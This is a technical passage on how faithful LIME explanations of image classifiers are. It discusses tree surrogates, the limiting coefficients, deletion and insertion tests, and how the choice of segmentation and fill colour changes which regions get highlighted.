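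Inception labelled one picture African chameleon with a probability of 0.9935. The average probability for that label was 0.64 over the masked copies, 0.88 over those that kept superpixel 28, 0.96 over those that also kept superpixel 22, and 0.991 over those that kept superpixel 30 as well. A reader can see from this path that superpixel 28 accounts for most of the increase.

Shi and colleagues compared the tree with a linear surrogate on another picture, whose top classes were table lamp, studio couch and pillow.

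| Class | Inception's probability | Linear estimate | Tree estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lamp | 0.479 | 0.626 | 0.431 |
| Studio couch | 0.420 | 0.681 | 0.468 |
| Pillow | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.019 |

The tree surrogate came closer to Inception's predictions than the linear one for all three classes. The linear estimates for table lamp and studio couch add up to 1.31, although the probabilities of two classes can't total more than one. The comparison covers only one photograph for Inception and measures the error only on the unmasked picture, so it doesn't show how well either surrogate predicts the effect of hiding part of the picture. The tree also took less time to fit, 0.006 seconds against 0.029 for table lamp, but this saving hardly matters when the network's own predictions take minutes.

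MATLAB has since adopted tree surrogates, and its function for explaining images fits a regression tree by default, according to MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using LIME*. MATLAB and the Python package may therefore give different results for the same network and picture.

### One tree for several classes

Tree-LIME still grows a separate tree for each class. In the lamp picture, the tree for table lamp splits first on superpixel 6 and the tree for studio couch on superpixel 36, so a reader can't line up their branches to see how one change affects both classes. *LIMEtree* (2020) uses a single tree for several classes. Each leaf holds one estimate per class, so a reader can follow one branch to see how the same changes affect the estimates for tennis ball, golden retriever and Labrador retriever.

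To fit the tree, the method adds up the squared errors for all the explained classes, weights them by proximity as LIME does, and halves the sum so that it can't exceed 1. It keeps adding splits until the error falls below a level the user chooses. In one variant, it replaces each leaf's average with the network's actual probabilities for the least-masked picture in that leaf. Any statement taken from the leaf, such as "without the ball, this is a golden retriever", is then exactly true of at least one picture.

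Sokol and Flach compared the method with LIME on 1,659 ImageNet pictures, using Inception V3. They used so few segments that they could score every possible mask, and they filled hidden segments with black. The table gives the mean weighted squared error, where lower is better.

| Class explained | Linear surrogate | Tree at two thirds of full depth | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 0.0367 | 0.0060 | 0 |
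| Second | 0.0114 | 0.0024 | 0 |
| Third | 0.0063 | 0.0013 | 0 |
| All three together | 0.0272 | 0.0048 | 0 |

For the highest-scoring class, these figures mean that the linear surrogate's estimate of the probability is typically off by about 0.19, and the tree's by about 0.08. The linear surrogates used every segment, so a limit on the number of segments can't explain the gap.

The complete tree has no error because it has one leaf for every mask and stores the network's outputs there. It needs 256 leaves for eight segments and would need 2⁶⁰ for 60 superpixels. Even the shallower tree, at about two thirds of full depth, can require more numbers than the linear surrogates. With eight segments, its five levels allow 32 leaves with three estimates each, or 96 numbers, while three linear surrogates need 27, including their intercepts.

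The lower error also comes from the shape of the surrogate, not from fitting the classes together. A tree fitted only to the highest-scoring class had the same average error on that class as the shared tree, 0.0060. For linear surrogates that use all the superpixels, ridge regression gives each class the same coefficients whether the classes are fitted jointly or separately. A shared tree helps the reader by showing every class on the same branches.

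In the dog picture, hiding only the ball changes the prediction from tennis ball to golden retriever. Hiding both the ball and one segment of the dog changes it back, possibly because the black patch keeps the ball's outline. With the ball still visible, hiding three other segments, including the dog's face, gives golden retriever at 54%, even though LIME's coefficient for the face was strongly positive for that class. Hiding the ball and three more segments, but not the face, raises Labrador retriever from 0.04% to 98%.

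A small tree can still give misleading estimates. Sokol and Flach limited the tree to two levels so that they could draw it, and it gave the two breeds almost equal probabilities for pictures with the face but no ball. When only the ball was missing, the network gave golden retriever 97%. The tree's leaf for these pictures averages over 64 masks, most of which also hide several other segments, so the average is a poor guide to the network's prediction for the nearly complete picture.

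Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Participants saw a picture of objects such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and judged whether the presence of one object raised, lowered or did not affect the network's confidence in another. They answered 25% more of the questions correctly with the shared tree than with LIME's separate explanations. Yet all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult. Eight people are too few to settle which format works better, but their ratings suggest that the separate explanations felt clearer than they were. Sokol and Flach propose using software to extract short statements from the tree, so that users could read "without the ball, golden retriever" without tracing the branches themselves.

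## Do the highlighted regions match what the model computes?

Nobody has an independent account of how Inception recognises a tree frog, so there is nothing to check the highlighted face against. Researchers have tested LIME on models simple enough that the right explanation is clear from the model itself. For real networks, they use indirect checks, such as deleting the highlighted regions or comparing them with the output of another method.

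### Text classifiers with a known answer

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2016 on classifiers that label product reviews as positive or negative. They used 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, with 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. They trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees, which are both readable, and limited them to at most ten words per review, so they knew exactly which words a model used for a given review.

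For each test review, LIME scored 15,000 masked copies and returned ten words. Average recall, the share of the words the model used that appeared in LIME's list, was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. A rival method, which approximated the whole classifier with a smooth function and took its gradient, had low recall.

Recall doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant words. If a model used four words of a review, a list of those four plus six it ignored would still score 100%. The test also suits LIME unusually well because these classifiers receive a list of the words present, so deleting a word changes exactly one input and requires no replacement.

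The 90% figure is good evidence about short lists of words, but it doesn't apply to patches of a photograph, because neither model was an image network. Inception has no input that corresponds to a superpixel, and hiding a superpixel means replacing it with a fill that may itself affect the score.

### The limit that the coefficients approach

For images, the most useful results are mathematical. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of masks grows, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values that depend on the model, the picture, its superpixels, the fill and the kernel width. They also derived a formula for these values. With it, one can work out LIME's explanation of a simple model on paper and compare it with what the model actually computes.

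The limit is linear in the model, which means that if a model's score is the sum of two other scores, its explanation is the sum of their explanations, even if the model itself is not linear. For example, GoogLeNet's winning entry averaged the probabilities of seven networks, so LIME's coefficients for the average would be the averages of the seven networks' coefficients.

The formula is complicated for a narrow kernel but short for a wide one, where all masks count equally:

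coefficient of region j = 2 · (mean score with region j kept − mean score over all masks)

The factor of 2 arises because a coin toss decides whether each mask keeps region j. Half of the masks keep it, so the overall mean lies halfway between the mean with the region and the mean without it. Doubling the difference between the mean with the region and the overall mean therefore gives the full difference between having the region and not having it. In the earlier example with three regions, the mean was 0.725 with the face kept and 0.425 over all eight masks. Twice the difference is 0.60, the coefficient from the equally weighted fit. LIME's default weights have little effect, so the short formula approximates the software's output fairly well.

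Garreau and Mardaoui also calculated how many masks guarantee coefficients close to the limit. Leaving out constants, the number grows as

d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) / ε²

where d is the number of superpixels, ν the kernel width and ε the error allowed. For a probability, with 60 superpixels, the default width of 0.25 and their full constants, keeping the error below 0.1 with 95% certainty would take about 3 × 10⁴⁹ masks. Only about 10¹⁸ different masks exist for such a picture, and scoring each of them once would give the limit exactly.

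The bound is therefore far too loose to be useful in practice, and Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that it is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. It doesn't show whether 1,000 masks are enough. The theorem establishes that a limit exists, but how close a particular run comes to it has to be measured by experiment, and repeated runs vary.

### A detector that needs several regions

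Garreau and Mardaoui applied the formula to a shape detector for greyscale pictures, which returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the shape is present and the fill is black, hiding any superpixel that contains part of the shape makes the detector return 0.

If the shape lies inside one superpixel, the score is 1 whenever the mask keeps that superpixel. The mean score is 1 over the masks that keep it and 1/2 over all masks, so its coefficient is 2 · (1 − 1/2) = 1. The other superpixels all get 0, so LIME correctly attributes the score to the superpixel containing the shape.

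If the shape spans p superpixels, the score is 1 only when the mask keeps all of them. The wide-kernel coefficient follows in three steps:

- Over all masks, the mean score is 1/2ᵖ, the chance that p fair coins all come up heads.
- Among masks that keep one of these superpixels, only p − 1 coins still matter, so the mean is 1/2ᵖ⁻¹.
- The difference is 1/2ᵖ, and doubling it gives a coefficient of 1/2ᵖ⁻¹.

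A superpixel outside the shape doesn't change the mean, so its coefficient is 0. Garreau and Mardaoui checked these predictions on a handwritten digit by running LIME five times with 1,000 masks each. The coefficients were close to the predicted values.

The coefficient formula also implies that the coefficients of all p regions sum to p/2ᵖ⁻¹ and that, with equal weights, the surrogate's R² is p/(2ᵖ − 1).

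| Superpixels the shape spans | Coefficient of each | Sum of the coefficients | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

LIME finds the right superpixels in every row, at least with enough masks. Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring and describe the importance as evenly divided among the superpixels. But with more than two superpixels, the sum of their coefficients also shrinks. Hiding any one of the eight superpixels in the last row drops the score from 1 to 0, yet each has a coefficient of only 0.01. In a run of 1,000 masks, only about four would leave all eight visible, so the estimate would depend on those few images.

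The interaction in the earlier frog example is a detector of this kind that spans two regions, so the surrogate split the interaction's 0.20 equally between the face and the hands.

LIME ranks regions by their coefficients, so small coefficients matter. Suppose a network raises its score by 0.80 only when a frog's entire face is visible, and the segmentation has cut the face into five superpixels. Each of the five gets a coefficient of 0.05. A patch of background that adds 0.10 by itself would rank above all of them, although removing it from the full image lowers the score by only 0.10, while removing any piece of the face lowers it by 0.80. Even a sliver of the face that falls into a neighbouring superpixel halves the coefficients, just as an equal split would.

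### Regions that resemble their fill

A linear model is even simpler. It multiplies each pixel's brightness x(u) by a fixed weight λ(u) and adds up the results. When LIME hides a superpixel, each of its pixels changes from its original brightness to the brightness of the fill, so the score changes by

Σ λ(u) · [original(u) − fill(u)]

with the sum running over the pixels of that superpixel. The effect is the same whatever else the mask hides, so the surrogate can match the model exactly, and this sum is the superpixel's coefficient for any kernel width.

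A region's coefficient depends on both the model's weights and how much the region differs from its fill. If a region has 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model gives each pixel a weight of 0.001, the region adds 0.8 to the score.

| Fill | Brightness of the fill | Coefficient of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The region's own mean | 0.8 | 0 |

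When the software uses its default fill, which is the region's own mean, LIME gives this region a coefficient of zero. Even a strongly patterned region gets a coefficient of exactly zero if the weights are equal across it, because the brighter and darker pixels cancel out around the mean. The default fill can therefore reveal that a linear model responds to a pattern within a region, but not that it responds to the region's average brightness or colour.

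Black fill has the same weakness for black regions. Garreau and Mardaoui built a linear model whose largest weights were in the lower right corner of a picture of a digit. The superpixel there was black, so LIME with black fill gave it a coefficient of zero.

Each of these coefficients correctly gives the effect of replacing a region with a particular fill, but a coefficient near zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the region. If someone explained the frog picture with the default fill, for instance, hiding a smooth green patch would leave a flat patch of nearly the same green. The pool table score might depend heavily on the green background, and the explanation still wouldn't highlight it.

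### Comparison with integrated gradients

Real networks are not linear, but a linear approximation may be accurate enough to predict LIME's coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this with integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for models whose internals are accessible.

Integrated gradients start from a baseline picture, for which Garreau and Mardaoui used LIME's fill. The method fades the baseline gradually into the photograph, takes the gradient of the score at each step, and averages the gradients for each pixel. A pixel's contribution is then

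[original(u) − fill(u)] · average gradient at u

Averaging the gradients avoids the problem that they nearly vanish when a network is confident. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel and rises from 0.01 to 0.99 along the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))) as the pixel's value x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at the end of the path is only 0.07, but the average along the path is 0.99, which matches the total rise. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that with many pixels, the contributions always add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

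If the average gradients serve as the weights of a linear model, the formula from the linear case predicts that LIME's coefficient for each superpixel is the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five superpixels with the largest positive values under each method. They measured the overlap as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They made this comparison for four networks of their own on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 pictures and for three standard networks on 1,000 ImageNet challenge pictures.

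| Network | Pictures | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

Two random lists of five from 60 superpixels would have an overlap of about 0.05. The overlap for Inception V3 is seven times that, but the lists still typically share only two or three of their five superpixels. The near-perfect match is for a network that classified just 35% of its pictures correctly. Agreement weakens as networks become deeper and more accurate, as one would expect if a linear approximation describes them less and less well.

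Integrated gradients and LIME differ more in the values they give regions than in which regions they list. In a smooth version of the shape detector, the score is the product of p regions' visibility, each running from 0 (all fill) to 1 (original). Integrated gradients give each region 1/p, while LIME gives it 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With five regions, both methods list the same five, but the value for each is 0.20 with integrated gradients and 0.06 with LIME.

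Overlap between two methods doesn't show that either is right. Here both use the same fill, so both give a score of zero to a region that matches it. Both also produce one number per region, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that integrated gradients don't address interactions between inputs. Low overlap doesn't show which method is wrong, either. LIME gets its scores from pictures with some patches missing, while integrated gradients uses pictures that are faded all over, and a network may respond differently to the two. The comparison doesn't work for a random forest, because its score changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Garreau and Mardaoui state that they did not evaluate the summed gradients as explanations.

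### Deleting and inserting the regions

Another way to check an explanation is to remove the highlighted regions and see how the model's score changes. If those regions matter most, removing them first should make the score fall quickly. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) developed this into a test that removes regions in order of their supposed relevance. The test also removes the least relevant regions first, which should keep the score high for as long as possible. A large gap between the two score curves suggests that the explanation ranks the regions well.

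A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. It is the average drop in the score over all the steps:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ]

Here x₀ is the original picture, xₖ is the picture after k removals, and k runs from 0 to L. Researchers then average the result over many pictures. In the three-region example, LIME ranks the face first, then the hands, then the background.

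| Order of removal | Scores, starting from the original | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Face, hands, background | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Background, hands, face | 0.90, 0.85, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.31 |

No other order gives a higher AOPC than LIME's, so the explanation passes. But the test uses only the order. Coefficients of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05 would get the same AOPC as 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, so passing the test doesn't show that their sizes are right.

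Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a closely related pair of tests in *RISE*. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the class's probability, where lower is better. Insertion adds the most important pixels first to an empty or blurred canvas, and a higher area is better. Neither test judges an explanation by how well it matches a hand-drawn outline of the object. If a network recognises cars partly by the road, comparing the explanation with an outline of the car would penalise it for correctly including the road.

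RISE, the explanation method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, is close to LIME. It also scores randomly masked pictures, and a pixel's importance is the average score of the pictures that keep it. LIME's wide-kernel formula uses the same overall mean for every region, so ranking regions by their coefficients gives the same order as ranking them by this average. The main difference is that RISE hides soft-edged blocks on a randomly shifted grid, while LIME hides superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues blame the superpixels for what they regard as LIME's inferior maps.

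*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports results from both tests for several methods, and the table shows its ImageNet averages. DeepLIFT passes contributions back through the network layer by layer, and XRAI ranks whole regions.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
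| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

LIME scores better than integrated gradients on insertion but worse on deletion. XRAI ranks second on one test and last on the other. These rankings use average scores, which vary widely between pictures; the standard deviation of LIME's insertion score is 0.25.

Patch size explains part of the conflict. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid of one explanation method and found that finer, sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser ones did better on insertion. LIME's superpixels are coarse, which may be why it does relatively well on insertion. The same paper argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*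 (2021) makes the same argument and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. The argument is reasonable, though *Making Sense of Dependence* also reports that its own method outperforms the others on deletion and that RISE does very well on insertion.

A more basic weakness is that both tests use pictures unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that filling in an oval region on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict "balloon" with high confidence. In the frog picture, LIME highlighted a red heart for the same class. An insertion test that pasted the heart onto a plain canvas might therefore seem to confirm the explanation when the outline of the patch had produced much of the score. Petsiuk and colleagues reduce the problem by inserting pixels into a blurred copy of the photograph. For deletion they use a constant colour, because networks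 can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings.

The test may also fill removed regions differently from LIME. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) compared LIME with its own method on the network VGG16, replacing the pixels of one superpixel at a time with random values. LIME had the lower AOPC. But LIME's coefficients estimate the effect of replacing a region with LIME's own fill, and replacing regions with noise may produce a different ranking.

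### Is the region enough, or is it needed?

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect fills. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of its criteria resemble insertion and deletion but use a single step. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the selected inputs remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected inputs are removed, so higher is better.

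Suppose a network gives a photograph of two frogs on a leaf a score of 0.90 for "tree frog". One explanation of that score highlights the left frog, and a second highlights the leaf.

| Selected region | Score with only this region | Score without this region | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left frog | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Leaf | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The frog ranks higher on sufficiency, because keeping only one frog preserves half of the score. The leaf ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because nothing compensates for removing it, whereas the right frog compensates when the left one is removed. Neither criterion is wrong, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves open which comparisons matter, and that the choice should be justified by how people use the explanation. Someone who wants to know what would change the network's answer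 has reason to prefer comprehensiveness.

Shah and Sheppard, in *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, tested whether LIME's top superpixels are sufficient for Inception V3 to classify a picture correctly. They trained the network to tell cats from dogs, which it did without error on the test pictures, and then blacked out everything except the top superpixels for the correct class. With one superpixel left, the network still classified 85% of the cats correctly, and with 25, about half of the picture, it classified 95% correctly. It did much worse on dogs with few superpixels and reached 90% only with 25.

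Shah and Sheppard suggest that dogs vary more than cats and so need longer explanations. The network may also tend to predict "cat" whenever most of a picture is missing. If it always did, it would label every cat correctly from any superpixel. A comparison with randomly chosen superpixels would help settle this, but Shah and Sheppard don't report one.

Shah and Sheppard's results for five kinds of flower were mixed. With 25 superpixels the network recognised 29% of dandelions, compared with 67% from the full pictures. It recognised roses and sunflowers better from the superpixels than from the full pictures, which they attribute to LIME filtering out noise. The improvement may equally be due to the experiment's design. LIME explained the correct class even where the network had chosen another, so the selection favoured regions that raise the correct class's score and dropped those that raise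 its rivals' scores.

A new network trained on only five highlighted superpixels per picture scored about 90% on full pictures of cats and dogs, even though the original network often misclassified those same five-superpixel pictures. A region can therefore contain plenty of information about a class without being enough for the original network to classify the picture correctly.

### How well the surrogate fits

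In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME can't explain their example of a sepia detector, and may fail on a model that is strongly non-linear close to the picture. They recommended reporting the surrogate's fit, which reveals some failures better than others. In the shape detector that spans five superpixels, an R² of 0.16 clearly indicates that the coefficients don't describe the model's behaviour, even though they point to the right places. In the three-region example, R² was high even though the surrogate missed the interaction. For the sepia detector, the result would depend on how hidden patches are filled. Filling them with their mean colour keeps the tint, so the score might hardly change and every coefficient would be near zero. Filling them with grey would remove the tint. If the score fell steadily as more patches turned grey, a linear surrogate would fit well and LIME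 would highlight five patches that are no more sepia than the rest.

R² is also inflated when LIME calculates it on the masks it used for fitting. With 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, even random scores would give an R² of about 0.06, because the surrogate has 60 coefficients to adjust. With 150 masks, Xplique's default, the figure would be about 0.40 without a ridge penalty. Measuring the error on a fresh set of masks would avoid the problem.

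Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, report how well LIME's surrogate fit six networks. The average R² ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, and single explanations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. Chance could account for as much as 0.13 of these values, because the images had up to 150 superpixels and the study used 1,200 masks. Re Depaolini and Hasson advise caution in reading their own maps, since LIME's coefficients explain the network only if the surrogate approximates it well.

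### Equally good predictions, different explanations

Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to know whether an explanation of a network could reveal what people look at. Their networks predicted how authentic people judge AI-generated pictures to be, using average ratings by 25 people for 1,367 images. They took six networks already trained on photographs and, without changing them, trained a small additional network on top of each to predict the rating. They repeated this training ten times per network with different random starting points and divisions of the data. LIME then explained the predicted rating, a single number, instead of a class probability.

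The ten versions of each architecture gave similar LIME maps, with average correlations between 0.76 and 0.88. Correlations between architectures were low, and the highest was between VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly the same design. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 predicted the ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63, but their maps didn't agree. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each architecture's ten maps before comparing architectures, so random variation in the masks is unlikely to explain the low correlations.

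The agreement within an architecture is partly expected, because the ten versions shared the same frozen network and differed only in the small part on top. Other explanation methods also disagreed between architectures. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network, gave low to moderate correlations. A method that masks small squares of the picture one at a time gave correlations near zero, except for the VGG pair.

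These results don't show that LIME misdescribed any of the networks. Two networks can rate whole pictures similarly while responding to different parts of them, in which case faithful explanations should differ. There is separate evidence that the networks used different information. Ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated (0.84), so a network could predict authenticity by tracking quality. When Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of quality, the two VGG networks predicted almost nothing about authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions still correlated weakly with it (0.15 to 0.24).

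They call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that the predictions don't determine the explanation. A researcher who had tried only DenseNet161 might have concluded that its highlighted regions are the ones people rely on. Barlow Twins, whose predictions are equally accurate, could have led to the same conclusion about other regions.

Averaging all 60 versions improved the predictions, raising their correlation with the human ratings to 0.73. LIME's surrogates fitted this combined model somewhat better, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. But LIME's maps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with the maps made by masking small squares directly, and Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded that LIME was not a workable substitute for the slower method. The two methods hide areas of different shapes and sizes, so their maps should differ somewhat even if both describe the model correctly.

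## How much does the explanation depend on segmentation, fill colour and chance?

Two people can use LIME to explain the same class for the same photograph and network and still highlight different regions. One may have used larger superpixels, or filled the hidden ones with black instead of their mean colour. Even with identical settings, the results can differ because each run draws new random masks.

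### Regions that cut objects or join them

SLIC, a common alternative to quickshift, works in the same five-dimensional space of colour and position but groups the pixels with K-means. It spreads a chosen number of centres over the picture, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. SLIC's superpixels are compact, and the user can set their approximate number.

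Neither algorithm uses any information about objects. Either can leave a strip of an object in the neighbouring superpixel, which halved the coefficients in the earlier shape detector. Either can also join two things in one superpixel, which then has a single coefficient for both. If a red heart raises the balloon score by 0.20 and the leaf next to it lowers the score by 0.20, a superpixel that contains both gets a coefficient of zero and never appears in the explanation.

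Scanned documents are prone to both errors because their content follows the layout of a page rather than the outlines of objects. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared segmentations on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories such as letters and invoices. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 320,000 of the scans and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. LIME filled hidden regions with black and used between 100 and 8,000 masks. Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried text boxes from character-recognition software, a regular grid, and combinations of the two.

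The table gives their averages. Agreement between runs is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two runs rank the regions in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
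| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the higher agreement both to regions that match the page layout and to the smaller number of regions. The second reason has better support. The plain grid ignores the layout and cuts through lines of text, yet with only 16 regions it has the highest agreement. Adding finer and finer grids to the text boxes lowers the agreement to 0.615, well below SLIC. When a picture has many regions, each has a small effect on the score, so chance differences between the masks can easily change the ranking.

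The text boxes also scored best on insertion and deletion, but these scores are hard to compare across segmentations. Adding one region for everything outside the boxes cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. Without that region, LIME probably never hid the rest of the page, so the insertion test would have started from a page with its lines and margins intact instead of a black one.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME exposed a known flaw. Many RVL-CDIP scans carry identification codes specific to one category, and networks trained on the collection often rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that this affects 25% to 50% of predictions. In their own check of 60 scans, the text-box version ranked the code first in 15. The SLIC version ranked it among the top five regions in only five of those 15 scans. In the other ten, the code's average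 rank was about 39, and its lowest was 71. A text box encloses the code closely, while a SLIC superpixel tends to merge it with the surrounding paper.

This comparison favours the text boxes, since their ranking determined which 15 scans to examine. Even so, someone who looked only at SLIC's top five would have missed the code in ten of those scans.

### Regions from a segmentation model

For photographs, *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces superpixels with segments from SAM (Segment Anything), a large network trained to outline objects in many kinds of images. Its method, DSEG-LIME, prompts SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points and drops segments smaller than 500 pixels. The remaining segments can overlap. For example, SAM may return both a car and its door. DSEG-LIME therefore measures how much of one segment lies inside another and arranges them in a tree, with the car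 above the door. LIME uses only the top level of the tree, with any leftover pixels assigned to the nearest segment. For more detail, a second round splits the highest-ranked segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

Knab and colleagues tested the top level on 100 ImageNet pictures and four networks. They tuned four conventional segmentation algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, 21 on average, and drew 256 masks per explanation. In one test, they removed the highlighted regions, at most three per picture, and counted how often the predicted class changed. The table compares SAM with SLIC when each is used with standard LIME. A lower compactness score means a smaller highlighted area.

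| Network | Class changed, SAM | Class changed, SLIC | Compactness, SAM | Compactness, SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Vision transformer | 82 | 74 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

SAM's regions did better for every network, but their lead was 33 pictures for EfficientNetB4 and only three for ConvNeXt. They also covered more of the picture, and removing a larger area is more likely to change the prediction. The advantage largely disappeared when the test kept only the highlighted regions. In that test, EfficientNetB4 gave the original class for 77 pictures with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with watershed, another conventional algorithm.

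Stability hardly differed between the segmentation algorithms. Over 16 runs on EfficientNetB4, the coefficients had an average standard deviation of 0.010 with SAM and 0.011 or 0.012 with the others. Knab and colleagues had matched the number of regions, so this result fits the view that the number of regions affects stability more than how an algorithm draws their borders.

The second level of the tree gives more detail but performed worse. Removing the parts it highlighted changed EfficientNetB4's prediction for 45 pictures, compared with 72 at the top level. The second level can still be informative. When the network labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra as a zebra, with a probability of 0.17, the top level highlighted the whole animal, while the second level picked out areas with zebra-like patterns.

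Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people, recruited online, to rate explanations of 20 pictures from 1 to 5. Explanations using SAM's regions averaged 4.16, compared with 3.01 for SLIC and 1.99 for quickshift. These ratings measure how sensible an explanation looks. SAM outlines whole objects regardless of what the network responds to, so the explanation could show a neat outline of a gorilla even if the network recognised gorillas only by a patch of fur. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

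### Regions drawn by the user

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user correct the superpixel borders. The user draws an outline around an object or uploads one, and K-means then divides the areas inside and outside it separately, so no superpixel crosses the outline. The user also chooses the number of superpixels on each side, which helps when a skin lesion needs finer detail than the skin around it.

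LIMEcraft can also recolour, reshape, rotate, move or remove the outlined object. In one example, a network classified a photographed skin lesion as a melanocytic naevus, a common mole, with 54.79% probability. After the user recoloured the lesion, the network predicted benign keratosis with 99.80% probability. Hiding the lesion would have shown that it affected the prediction without isolating the effect of its colour.

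To test robustness, Hryniewska and colleagues added noise to ten pictures of handwritten digits. Under strong noise, LIME's explanations changed more than LIMEcraft's. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because LIMEcraft kept the user's outline fixed while LIME segmented each noisy picture again. In a separate study, 20 people used both tools on Inception V3 and rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, though they disagreed on whether they would want to use it in future.

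Hryniewska and colleagues point out that people who outline image regions by hand may leave out features they don't expect to matter. For example, someone who didn't know about the identification codes in RVL-CDIP would have no reason to outline one.

### What the fill adds to the picture

Coin-toss masks turn about half of a photograph into flat patches. Almost no training pictures look like this, so a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs can't be used to predict how it will respond to masked ones. Its score may depend on the edges and shapes of the patches as well as on the missing content.

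A flat patch may also fail to hide its object. Replacing a region with a similar colour changes little, as the earlier linear example showed, and the outline of the patch can reveal what was there. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) use a photograph containing a sticking plaster, which ImageNet labels "Band Aid". They tried eight fills, including black, the mean colour of the whole picture and the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important region with any of them.

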